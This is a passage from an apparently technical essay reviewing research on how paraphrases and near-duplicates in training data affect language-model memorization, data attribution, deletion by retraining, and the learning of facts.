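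Hidden states, however, supply only the first of the two factors in a layer's gradient. The error signal can reverse the effect. Consider the reactor sentence and a version that says "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday". Up to the day, the two texts are the same, so the model's hidden states are exactly equal. Suppose the model gives each of the seven days a probability of 1/7. The error signal at the output is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The inner product of the Tuesday signal with itself is 6/7. With the Thursday signal it is

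$$7 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^2 - \tfrac{1}{7} - \tfrac{1}{7} = -\tfrac{1}{7}.$$

At this position, training on the Thursday sentence makes the model worse at predicting Tuesday. An embedding model would still almost certainly rate the two sentences as near-duplicates. Their gradients are similar at the other positions, so even the cosine similarity of the full gradients could be high while the gradients point in opposing directions at the one token that carries the fact.

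Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of ranking training documents by relevance to a model's output, based on gradients, internal states, external embeddings or word overlap. Across five tasks and seven fine-tuned models, methods that used the same kind of information represented the documents in similar ways. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and depended on the task, but varied little from model to model. Deleting every document above some embedding similarity will therefore remove a different set than deleting the documents with the closest gradients.

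The weight update is computed from the gradient, so gradient similarity is the only one of these measures directly tied to training. The others are useful to the extent that they predict gradient similarity. A high cosine between embeddings is a good reason to inspect a pair of texts, but that cosine can't be used as $c$ in the first-order rule.

### Do paraphrases rank among the most influential texts?

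Researchers in data attribution try to trace a model's output back to the training texts responsible for it. Many use influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a text $x$ would change if a training text $z$ had been missing. The score is

$$I(z, x) = g(x)^{\top} H^{-1} g(z),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that corrects for the curvature of the loss. Without the correction, this is the inner product from the first-order rule. If paraphrases can replace a removed text, they should get high scores.

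Close paraphrases do. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite a training passage with increasing freedom, then ranked about 320,000 training texts by their contribution to each rewrite. They also ranked them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words. The original passage came out as follows:

| New text | Rank by gradients | Rank by shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 |
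| Heavy paraphrase | about 32 | about 2 |
| Different text on a similar topic | about 146 | about 20,900 |

A rank of 146th out of 320,000 is still high for a text that shares almost nothing with the original except its subject. The heavy paraphrase's result is less impressive than it looks, because its rank by word overlap suggests that it kept many of the original's distinctive terms.

Hinterleitner and colleagues ran a similar test on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, using 988 of the question-and-answer pairs it was fine-tuned on. They paraphrased each pair and compared the paraphrase's gradient with those of the original and other similarly worded pairs. The original was the closest of five candidates 99.3% of the time. When they paraphrased only the question and let the model write its own answer, the figure fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance. The answers were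 typically many times longer than the questions, so they probably dominated the gradients.

Attribution becomes harder when many documents teach the same thing. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They then tested whether attribution methods could find those documents. With one document per fact, a gradient-based method called TRAK found it about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found under 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Comparing the model's final hidden states worked poorly throughout.

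The 50 documents must have had a substantial influence, since the model had no other source for the facts. Yu and colleagues attributed the failure partly to averaging, because the evidence was in a few tokens and the rest of each document obscured it. The factor of $1 - p$ made this worse by shrinking the gradient on the tokens that the model had learned. After they removed that factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of the right documents that the methods found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. A low cosine between two whole documents, measured after training, is therefore weak evidence that one cannot teach what the other did.

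Many of the texts with high scores aren't paraphrases. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that support particular facts or grammatical patterns. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 19% of the ten most influential sentences named both the city and the country, while 66% named just one. Some stated the same relation for a different country. The gradient thus picks up partial support that string filters and paraphrase searches would probably miss.

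Influence scores are only estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that recent studies have found them to correspond weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting a language model's data. Retraining is a more reliable test. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to study 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that the filters for each pattern had not matched lowered the model's accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

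## Verbatim text rebuilt from altered copies

Training models on altered copies of a passage is the most direct way to measure how much of its wording those copies restore. Shilov and colleagues planted altered copies in training data and measured how much each one added to memorization. Liu and colleagues deleted passages that a model could recite, trained a new model from scratch, and counted how many of those passages the new model could still recite.

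### Measuring what an altered copy is worth

Shilov and colleagues used canaries, passages that researchers plant in training data to test for later. Each canary was 100 tokens of ordinary-looking text generated by Meta's language model Llama-2. The researchers put half of the 200 canaries in the training data and left the other half out. Each planted canary appeared ten times in one of 100 public-domain books, once exactly and nine times with alterations. The researchers then trained an already pretrained model for one pass over the books, which totaled 8.8 million tokens.

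They measured memorization with membership inference, guessing from a model's output whether a text was in its training data. A model usually has a lower loss on text it has trained on. But some text is easy for any model to predict, so the main version of the test divides the model's loss on a canary by the loss of a second model that never trained on it. The lower the ratio, the more likely the canary was in the training data.

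The result is an AUC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen planted canary as more likely to have been in the training data than a randomly chosen canary that was left out. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.61 when each canary appeared once and 0.96 when each appeared ten times verbatim. When each canary appeared once verbatim and nine times with 10 tokens replaced, the AUC was 0.92.

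To turn this into a measure of what one altered copy contributes, the researchers also trained models on one exact copy of each canary, then two, and so on up to ten. They looked up how many exact copies would have produced the AUC that the altered copies produced. If that number is $\nu_{\text{eq}}$ and the canary appears $n$ times in total, the exact-duplicate equivalent is

$$\rho = \frac{\nu_{\text{eq}} - 1}{n - 1}.$$

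The formula subtracts 1 from both numbers because one of the ten copies was always exact. In one run, one exact copy plus nine copies with 10 replaced tokens had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Each altered copy was therefore worth $5.36 / 9 \approx 0.60$ of an exact one. The average over five runs was 0.65, so two such copies increase memorization more than one exact copy does.

The measure seems fairly robust. Three membership tests gave values of ρ between 0.452 and 0.455 for copies with 20 replaced tokens. Changing the learning rate had a large effect on how much the model memorized overall but little effect on ρ.

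### Replaced, inserted and shuffled tokens

For GPT-Neo, the value of a copy fell steadily as more of its tokens changed:

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | ρ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which have between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and found much the same pattern. Across the four models, ρ was 0.60 to 0.65 when 10% of the tokens were replaced and 0.13 to 0.19 when half were.

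The first few replacements weaken the effect disproportionately, with changes to 10% of the tokens reducing it by 35%. A likely reason is that changing a token also alters the context in which the model learns to predict later tokens. Cutting the same number of tokens off the end of a canary, which leaves the context for the remaining tokens intact, reduced memorization less.

Altered copies can have an effect even when they share only short runs of tokens with the original. When the researchers deleted 20 tokens spread across the canary, no copy shared more than four tokens in a row with the original, but ρ was still 0.38. To catch these copies, a filter would have to match runs of four tokens, which is too short to be practical.

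Inserting text lowered ρ less than replacing it did. The researchers cut each canary into five pieces of 20 tokens and put random tokens between the pieces. With one random token in each gap, ρ was 0.83, and with ten it was 0.70. Part of this score comes from the individual pieces, because a model that has memorized them separately will also assign a higher probability to the whole passage. To measure that part, the researchers scattered the pieces at random through the training data, which gave 0.48. The difference between 0.70 and 0.48 is the effect of having the pieces close together and in order, even with noise between them. Shilov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model's attention mechanism, which weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one, learns to ignore the insertions.

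Shuffling was more damaging. Reordering the pieces so that 10% of all token pairs changed their relative order cut ρ to about 0.53, and further shuffling lowered it more slowly. Copies cut into 10-token pieces and shuffled until half of the pairs had switched order still had a ρ of 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the same pieces were scattered through the data. Shilov and colleagues call this ability to assemble a passage from overlapping fragments *mosaic memory*.

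A model may be unable to recite a passage that a membership test can detect. When the researchers prompted GPT-Neo with the first half of each planted canary, it reproduced the second half exactly for only 4 of the 100, even after training on ten exact copies of each. A larger version with 2.7 billion parameters reproduced 5.

Altered copies brought the models' output closer to the original, so they contribute to recitation as well as to detectability. The researchers scored the similarity with BLEU, which counts shared runs of words and ranges from 0 to 1. The larger model averaged 0.06 after one exact copy and 0.31 after ten. With one exact copy and nine copies that each had 10 tokens replaced, it averaged 0.17, about 45% of the way between those two scores. This percentage is rough because the scores varied widely between canaries.

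### Paraphrases

For the table above, the researchers used RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, and picked plausible replacements from its ten most likely suggestions for each position. They then tried random tokens, which usually spoil the sense. With 10 tokens replaced, using random tokens instead of plausible ones lowered ρ from 0.65 to 0.54. Replacing 15 tokens with plausible ones, instead of 10, lowered ρ slightly more, to 0.52, so preserving the sense of the passage mattered less than preserving five of its hundred tokens.

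Another test used canaries that were close to gibberish from the start. Altered copies of these had about the same relative effect as altered copies of normal text, although the copies had hardly any meaning to share.

They also asked three language models to paraphrase the canaries, and trained GPT-Neo on one exact copy and nine paraphrases of each. The comparison with random replacements is instructive:

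| Altered copies | ρ | Tokens shared with the original | 4-grams shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 | 37 | 8 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 56 | 16 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 73 | 29 |
| 25 random replacements | 0.29 | 88 | 33 |
| 20 random replacements | 0.34 | 90 | 42 |

Paraphrases that shared more n-grams with the original contributed more to memorization, but even the most effective ones contributed no more than a copy with a fifth of its tokens replaced at random. Shilov and colleagues conclude that paraphrases contribute to memorization mostly through the tokens they happen to keep.

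That seems broadly right, but the table suggests that something else contributes too. GPT-4o's paraphrases matched the effect of 20 random replacements while sharing considerably fewer tokens and 4-grams with the original text. Shared meaning could explain the difference, but so could the random tokens, which add noise that a fluent paraphrase doesn't have. Three paraphrasing models are also too few to separate the effect of overlap from that of other qualities, such as how faithful the paraphrases were. The researchers accept that some memorization through meaning may occur.

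The version of the reactor sentence with "closed" instead of "shut" changes one word in eleven, so if these results carry over to short sentences, it would be worth roughly two thirds of an exact copy. The paraphrase about leaking coolant shares so few runs of words with the original that it would probably be worth even less than Llama-3's paraphrases.

Public accounts of the study have blurred this difference. Imperial College London's news article (Ntumba, 2026, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*) reports that "partially modified or reworded" text can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies. The results support this for light modification but not for rewording. The article describes a team on a confidential project whose members ask a chatbot to improve an email summary, rewrite some slides and draft talking points. A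 model trained on those conversations would memorize the project's *wording* mainly from sentences that people had pasted into several of them. It might learn the project's facts much more easily, but the canary experiments didn't test for facts.

### Fuzzy duplicates in a real training set

Lightly altered copies matter only if training data contain many of them. Shilov and colleagues looked for them in SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had already removed about half of the original text by deleting documents that shared most of their 13-grams with another document.

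The researchers chose 100 passages, each 100 tokens long and still occurring about 1,000 times, then searched for altered copies. They estimated that an average passage had about 4,000 altered copies within an edit distance of 14 tokens, and more than 20,000 within 50. In the canary experiments, they put ρ at 0.6 or more for copies within a distance of 14, and at 0.2 to 0.4 for copies near 50.

Suppose a developer deletes all 1,000 exact copies of such a passage and leaves the altered ones. Counting only the 4,000 closest, at the lowest value of ρ, what remains is worth

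$$4{,}000 \times 0.6 = 2{,}400$$

exact copies. The total before the deletion was 3,400, so the developer has removed less than 30% of the signal. Higher values of ρ, or the thousands of more distant copies, would make the share smaller still.

This sum is only illustrative. Shilov and colleagues measured ρ with nine altered copies at a time, and the effects of thousands are unlikely to add up in the same way, because each further copy has less effect on the model. They also kept one exact copy in the data throughout, so they did not test the case in the sum, where none remains. The value of 0.6 is slightly high at the edge of the range, since replacing 15 tokens gave 0.52. The counts are extrapolated from a search of 5% of the dataset.

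The choice of passages matters even more. The researchers picked text with 1,000 exact copies because they didn't expect a random passage to have many altered ones. The copies they found included software licences, nearly verbatim excerpts from books, and templated Wikipedia articles about French communes. The problem isn't marginal, since SlimPajama has more than 700,000 passages that occur at least 1,000 times. But the sum applies to text such as licences and much-quoted books, and a letter that someone posted online once may have no altered copies.

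For text that does recur, the researchers checked that natural variants behave like artificial ones. They repeated the canary experiment with 50 passages and their real altered copies from SlimPajama. The ρ was 0.71 for copies at a distance of 1 to 10, 0.67 at 21 to 30, and 0.32 at 41 to 50.

Standard filters would leave many of these altered copies in place. Removing every copy that shared a run of 50 tokens with the passage still left about 2,500 within an edit distance of 20. Document-level similarity is also a poor guide to memorization at this scale. In a comparison of several measures with ρ, 13-gram overlap was close to zero for most kinds of alteration, whether ρ was high or low. Edit distance followed ρ closely, but it takes far more computation. Searching 5% of the dataset for copies of a few hundred passages took four days on 80 processors.

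### Retraining without the passages

Liu and colleagues tested the case that the canary experiments leave out, in which no exact copy remains. They trained models of four sizes, from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether its most likely continuation matched the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 152,000 passages correctly.

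The researchers deleted all of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. They repeated this with stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch of text that shared a shorter run with one of the passages. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Shared run that triggers deletion | Passages still completed | Training data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 40% | 99.95% |
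| 20 tokens | 8% | 99.4% |
| 10 tokens | 2.6% | 98.4% |
| 5 tokens | 1.1% | 69% |

Liu and colleagues call passages that survive retraining "lingering sequences." After exact deletion, the share of passages that survived was about 40% for the three larger models and 48% for the smallest.

Most of the drop comes from the 20-token filter, which removes very little data. That fits the findings on mosaic memory, since a 20-token filter catches many of the lightly edited copies that contribute most to memorization. The 5-token filter discards nearly a third of the training data to prevent another 1.5% of the completions.

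Many of the passages that survived exact deletion came from templates. One was a genealogy page about the origin and coat of arms of "the Irish McSweeney family". The data also contained the same page for other surnames, so a model could learn the template from those and take the surname from the prompt. Another surviving passage was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which websites quote with small differences in punctuation and wording. The researchers picked six surviving passages at random, two for each of the three weaker filters, searched the training data for text within 20 token edits of each, and found near-duplicates of all six.

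After the 5-token filter, the surviving passages were mostly predictable patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table, a list of consecutive dates, and the abbreviations of the US states in order. Anyone who reads "10 x 1 = 10, 10 x 2 = 20" can continue the series without having seen that page. To test whether the passages were predictable, Liu and colleagues gave them to GPT-2 XL, a similar model trained on different data, and to a model trained on a separate part of the same web collection. The stricter the filter, the larger the share of surviving passages that both models completed. Either model might have memorized some passages from its own training data, but a language model used as a judge also classified more of these passages as patterns.

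A passage can look memorized for the same reason even when it is fairly technical. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a list of liver-test abbreviations that occurred only once in the training data of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model completed the list word for word. This looked like memorization from a single exposure, but a version saved before training reached that text also completed it.

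The 40% therefore combines outcomes that have different implications for a developer. If a model reproduces the Sixth Amendment from slightly different quotations, the deletion failed, because the wording was still in the data. If the model fills a template with a surname from the prompt, it reproduces the page but reveals nothing specific to that page. If it reproduces the alphabet, the deletion has still met the counterfactual standard. The researchers didn't report how the 40% divides among these cases. They also tested only the openings of documents, where headers and boilerplate are common, so the share could be lower for text in the middle of an article.

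Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-deletion test on a larger training run and got an even higher figure. They trained a version of OLMo 2, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, with every exact copy of 1,000 passages that an earlier version had completed removed from the data. The new model still completed 74.4% of those passages. Many of the passages the earlier version had memorized were software licences and other boilerplate.

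The higher figure is probably due in part to the study design. Liu and colleagues deleted every passage that the model had completed in their test, which would often have included several variants of the same licence or template. Bordt and Pawelczyk deleted only a sample of 1,000, so most of the related passages stayed in the data. Their dataset was also six times larger, so each passage was more likely to have a near-duplicate. Developers who delete a short list of passages from a very large dataset are closer to this second case, so the higher figure may be more realistic for them.

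These completions arose by accident, but people can also deliberately alter texts so that n-gram filters miss them but a model still learns to complete the originals.

### Shared tokens or shared meaning?

The canary experiments suggest that shared tokens matter most for memorization. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) concluded from gradient measurements that semantic duplicates act increasingly like exact ones as models improve, which seems to contradict the canary results.

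The two sets of numbers conflict less than the conclusions do. Kazdan and colleagues compared variants with random pairs, and in that comparison a variant can stand out consistently even at a modest cosine. By the first-order rule, a paraphrase with a cosine of 0.2, after subtracting what all texts share, counts as about a fifth of a copy. Paraphrases of the canaries had ρ values between 0.13 and 0.34, about what we would expect from such a cosine.

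Kazdan and colleagues used translations and surface changes, such as dropping 5% of the words, but no paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues tested paraphrases in the original language but no translations, so nobody has measured ρ for a translation.

Even so, model size could explain part of the disagreement. Shilov and colleagues tested the role of meaning only on GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and they warn that larger models might rely more on meaning. Their one comparison across sizes, which used token replacements, offers slight support for this. The 125-million-parameter version had somewhat higher values of ρ than the two larger ones, which they interpret as a sign that small models depend more on surface patterns. But the two larger versions behaved alike, and the smallest memorized so little that its ρ is hard to measure precisely. The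 retraining results don't do much to settle this either, because the lingering sequences that the researchers traced had close copies in the data, which would help even a model that ignored meaning.

The training procedure is another possible explanation. Shilov and colleagues continued training a finished model on a small set of books, with learning rates chosen to produce measurable memorization. All ten copies of a canary were in the same book, and the books averaged about 88,000 tokens. In full pretraining, the copies of a passage may be billions of tokens apart, and the model forgets much of the detail in between. Paraphrases could matter more there if a model retains the gist of a passage for longer than its wording, or less if the small contribution of each paraphrase fades before the next one appears. The OLMo 2 result shows that altered copies matter in full pretraining too, but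 not whether the effect comes from shared tokens or shared meaning.

The explanation that seems strongest to me is simpler, and it doesn't depend on scale.

The canary test measures how well a model predicts the exact words of a passage, while a gradient reflects everything the model learns from a document, including its subject and facts. Training on the German reactor sentence may teach a model that a coolant leak caused the shutdown. It does not teach the model that the English report used "shut down" rather than "closed" or "halted", and a test of verbatim memory depends on those word choices. Both findings can then be correct, because a model can learn the content from text with the same meaning, while learning the exact wording depends on shared tokens.

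Meaning does affect when a model recites memorized text. The Stanford AI Lab post examines the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, in which Mr. and Mrs. Dursley of Privet Drive are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". Models still ended the sentence this way when the prompt named the Weasleys, another family in the books, and some other words were changed. By swapping parts of the model's internal state, the researchers found that "thank" depended on abstract features of the name, such as its link to Harry Potter, while "much" depended only on the "thank" and "very" before it. These experiments changed the prompt rather than the training data, so they are consistent with the canary results. A model may need shared tokens to learn a sentence word for word, but later recite it from a prompt that shares only its meaning.

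An experiment could settle much of this by planting paraphrases and translations of invented passages, with no exact copies, in the pretraining data of models of several sizes. Researchers would then measure how well each model predicts the original wording, how well it answers questions about the content, and how similar the texts' gradients are. If the same paraphrases had a greater effect on wording in larger models, the token-based account would apply only to small models. If the wording score stayed low while the answers improved, the two groups would have been measuring different signals. Bordt and Pawelczyk have shown one way to reduce the number of training runs needed. They ran ten experiments within a single run, changing 1.8% of its tokens, with almost no effect on the model's overall performance. However, their largest model had 2.7 billion parameters, and the test would need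 much larger models to reach the sizes at which Kazdan and colleagues expect paraphrases to act like copies.

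## Facts learned from paraphrases

A paraphrase that barely helps a model learn a sentence's exact words still states the same fact. For a developer who wants to remove that fact, a paraphrase left in the training data can be a bigger problem than an exact copy. In experiments with invented facts, models trained on several wordings of a fact often answered questions about it better than models trained on one wording repeated many times.

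### One biography or five

Real facts are hard to test with, because a model that knows where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned it from a quiz that asked the same question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, and used templates to turn these into a six-sentence biography. They trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

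With one biography per person, the model trained on each text about 540 times. It learned to predict the personal details in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came straight after the name. A model five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better.

The researchers then varied the biographies while keeping the amount of training the same:

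| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

In the last three cases the model read each version only about 108 times. Translating biographies into French also raised accuracy, to about 40%.

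No number of exact copies that Allen-Zhu and Li tried came close to five varied versions for learning facts. The value of a paraphrase for learning facts therefore can't be expressed as a fraction of an exact copy, as Shilov and colleagues did for memorizing wording.

To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to predict a person's details from the model's hidden states at different points in the biography. After training on single biographies, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birth date, university and major works at Meta, without linking the employer to the person, so a question that gave only the name lacked the details it needed to recall the employer. After training on five varied and shuffled biographies,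 the classifier could identify all six details almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

Varied accounts of some people can help a model use facts about others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 other people to the training data, accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding books and Wikipedia articles instead did not have this effect, so the extra text probably has to resemble the biographies. Web data contain many varied accounts of famous people, so a developer can't assume a model will be unable to use a fact about an obscure person just because only one page states it.

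### Paraphrased biographies in web data

Wei and colleagues tested paraphrases in more realistic pretraining by training two more models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. They replaced the fictitious biographies they had inserted before with paraphrases written by GPT-4.1 mini, so a biography that had appeared 256 times in the earlier training data became 256 paraphrases. A program checked that every paraphrase still contained all of the person's details. The researchers also replaced the inserted questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic and professional subjects.

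The weakest attack on the biographies assumes the attacker already knows everything about a person except one detail. The attacker gives the model the biography in its original wording, fills the gap with each of about ten candidates, and picks the one the model assigns the highest probability. This found the right detail 100% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the original text, and 89% in the one trained on paraphrases. A random guess would be right about 10% of the time.

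The order reversed when the attacker knew only the name. For biographies that appeared many times in the data, the attacker recovered details more accurately from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than from the one trained on copies. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a stronger "semantic memory". Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier results suggest that a model trained on copies ties each detail to the text before it, so it may lose most of its cues when the attacker supplies only a name. But the advantage of paraphrases depended on the form of the attack and the size of the model. When the attacker asked for the detail outright instead of offering candidates, the attacker recovered nothing from the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases.

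Deleting the exact copies of a biography but leaving the paraphrases would therefore do very little to protect the person's privacy, and least against an attacker who knows only their name.

### Why paraphrased test questions taught nothing measurable

On MMLU, by contrast, both models scored no better than chance on the original test questions, even though they had trained on paraphrases of them.

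One likely reason is that the paraphrased biographies kept more of the original text. Every paraphrase had to contain the person's name and details unchanged, so the same pairs of strings recurred. A test question usually has no string like a name that every paraphrase must keep. "Which fault shut down the reactor on Tuesday?" and "What caused this week's outage at the plant?" have the same answer, but training on one can help with the other only if the model treats them as the same question.

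The tests also differed in format. In the biography test, the model compared possible details, such as two birthplaces. In the MMLU test, it had to give the letter of the right option. A model could have learned that the answer is a coolant leak and still fail to connect the leak with option C. Wei and colleagues saw a similar failure with exact copies of questions from another benchmark, WinoGrande. When they inserted the questions in multiple-choice form and tested the model in fill-in-the-blank form, its accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

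Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show that a model can learn a fact yet completely fail to produce it when the form of the prompt changes. They taught two copies of a small model the same fictional capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". Both copies could then complete that sentence almost perfectly. Given the list-style prompt "- Capital of X:", the first copy was right 0% of the time and the second 97.7% of the time. The only difference was that the second copy had earlier seen *other* capitals in five forms, which included questions and instructions but not the list form used in the test.

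This earlier practice didn't need to contain true information. Practice with wrongly matched capitals raised accuracy on the list prompt to 64%, and practice with currencies raised it to 90%. Without the practice, four times as much training on the new capitals left accuracy at zero. A small amount of practice, 5% of the full exposure, raised accuracy to 38% when it used request forms such as questions, but only to 0.3% when it used reworded statements.

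That last result seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's, probably because the two experiments test different obstacles. In the biographies, several other details came between a person's name and their employer, so the model could learn the wrong association. In "The capital of X is Y", no other detail comes between X and Y. Varied wording and order help a model attach a fact to the right name, and training on questions helps it produce the fact when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person.

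Jang and colleagues didn't test MMLU, and their finding may explain only part of the failure there. If GPT-4.1 mini kept the multiple-choice format when it paraphrased the questions, the models had some practice with that format. But Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of test questions is too few to teach a model the task. Asking the same models for the *text* of each answer would help separate these explanations. For now, the chance-level score shows only that the paraphrases didn't help the models pass this test, not that the models learned nothing from them.

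### Stating a fact and using it

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) later found the benefit of variety in larger models. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, they fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They then asked questions like whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They scored the answers both leniently, accepting any that correctly stated the fact, and strictly, requiring the right conclusion.

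When the training data repeated the fact in two fixed formats, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one. The models could often recite the fact but not apply it. With 24 varied examples, the gap fell to 3 or 4 points. Some of those examples worked through consequences of the fact, which might have given the answers away. But when the researchers used only varied prompts for recalling and rephrasing the fact, the gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Repeating the fixed statements more often did not consistently improve performance on questions that required applying the fact.

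O'Neill and colleagues also taught a model twenty facts one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if every fact had been taught with repeated statements, and 46% if every fact had been taught with varied examples. In a further experiment, teaching the later facts with varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, while how the earlier fact itself had been taught made no clear difference.

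Facts remained in a model even when it could no longer answer questions about them. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the statement of the fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. A developer who checks a removal by asking questions, and gets only wrong answers, could easily conclude that the fact is gone. But the model may still have it and produce it in response to a different prompt, or after some training on questions about something else.

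Variety can slow learning, which matters when a fact is rare. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny models on 100 artificial facts placed in up to nine of ten kinds of context. The more contexts a fact appeared in, the longer a model took to learn it. In some set-ups, facts that appeared in very few contexts never transferred to new ones, however long training continued. When training was short, an intermediate amount of variety worked best. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their model on each version of a biography about a hundred times, so their results are weak evidence about a fact that three web pages each state once.

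Real documents differ in style as well as wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) generated documents in several styles about invented events, and found that training on plain lists of the facts improved question answering least, while more diverse documents worked better. This suggests that a few news stories and blog posts missed by a filter could teach a model more than a bare list of facts would, even though the list looks like the most dangerous thing to miss.

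Developers now rephrase training data deliberately. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) presents a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the blog article *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), Moonshot had a model rewrite factual text in different styles, up to twice, instead of training on the same text repeatedly. This improved Kimi K2's results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. As with translated data, developers should filter the text before rewriting it.

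### The name in the question

Whether a model recalls even a well-learned fact can depend on how the question is worded, especially on the name it uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) built RedirectQA, a set of questions that ask for the same fact about the same person or thing under different names. They built it from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*.

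All 13 models tested changed some of their answers when the name changed. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. It identified the sport of the footballer José García Castro correctly only under his nickname, Pepillo II. In a preliminary test on another set of questions, 23.7% of the model's answer pairs were inconsistent. Small changes in spelling or punctuation caused few problems, but initials and other alternative names caused many more.

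The models don't seem to have stored a separate set of facts for each name, though. Nishida and colleagues counted how often each person or thing appeared in the training data under any name, and how often each particular name appeared. The total count predicted accuracy even after they controlled for the frequency of the name in the question. For names that Wikipedia uses as article titles, the name's own frequency added almost no predictive power. The most natural reading is that text about Jack Back taught the model facts about David Guetta, but the correlations are weak, mostly between 0.06 and 0.2, and can't establish this.

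If this is right, a filter that searches for someone's legal name leaves behind text that helps the model answer questions about that name. Testing the model with only the legal name could also miss a fact that the model gives readily when asked about the person by a nickname.

### Facts that no document states

Training data can also imply a fact without stating it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the city where a person works depends entirely on the employer. Deleting every sentence that gives one employee's city would probably achieve little if the data still named her employer and the employer's location.

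In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact from clues spread over many documents. They replaced the names of five large cities with labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city. Each example gave the approximate distance or direction between the labelled city and a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away. No example identified the city, and no single distance was enough to work it out.

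When asked what City 50337 was, the fine-tuned models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer without writing out any reasoning. When asked what people eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%. The unmodified model essentially failed when it had up to 200 of the same clues in its prompt, which suggests that the inference took place during fine-tuning.

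In a second task, which required more careful aggregation, the researchers trained models on individual flips of a biased coin and tested whether they could tell a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often gave the wrong bias when asked, but the probabilities they assigned to the two answers were enough to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 of GPT-4.

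These experiments made inference easier than it would be in pretraining. The fine-tuning data contained almost nothing but clues, and a label such as "City 50337" showed which clues belonged together. When the researchers removed the labels in a task about arithmetic functions, the models did better than chance but poorly. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous subjects, which would require much more complex reasoning. Today's models are far stronger, and GPT-4 had already done better than GPT-3.5.

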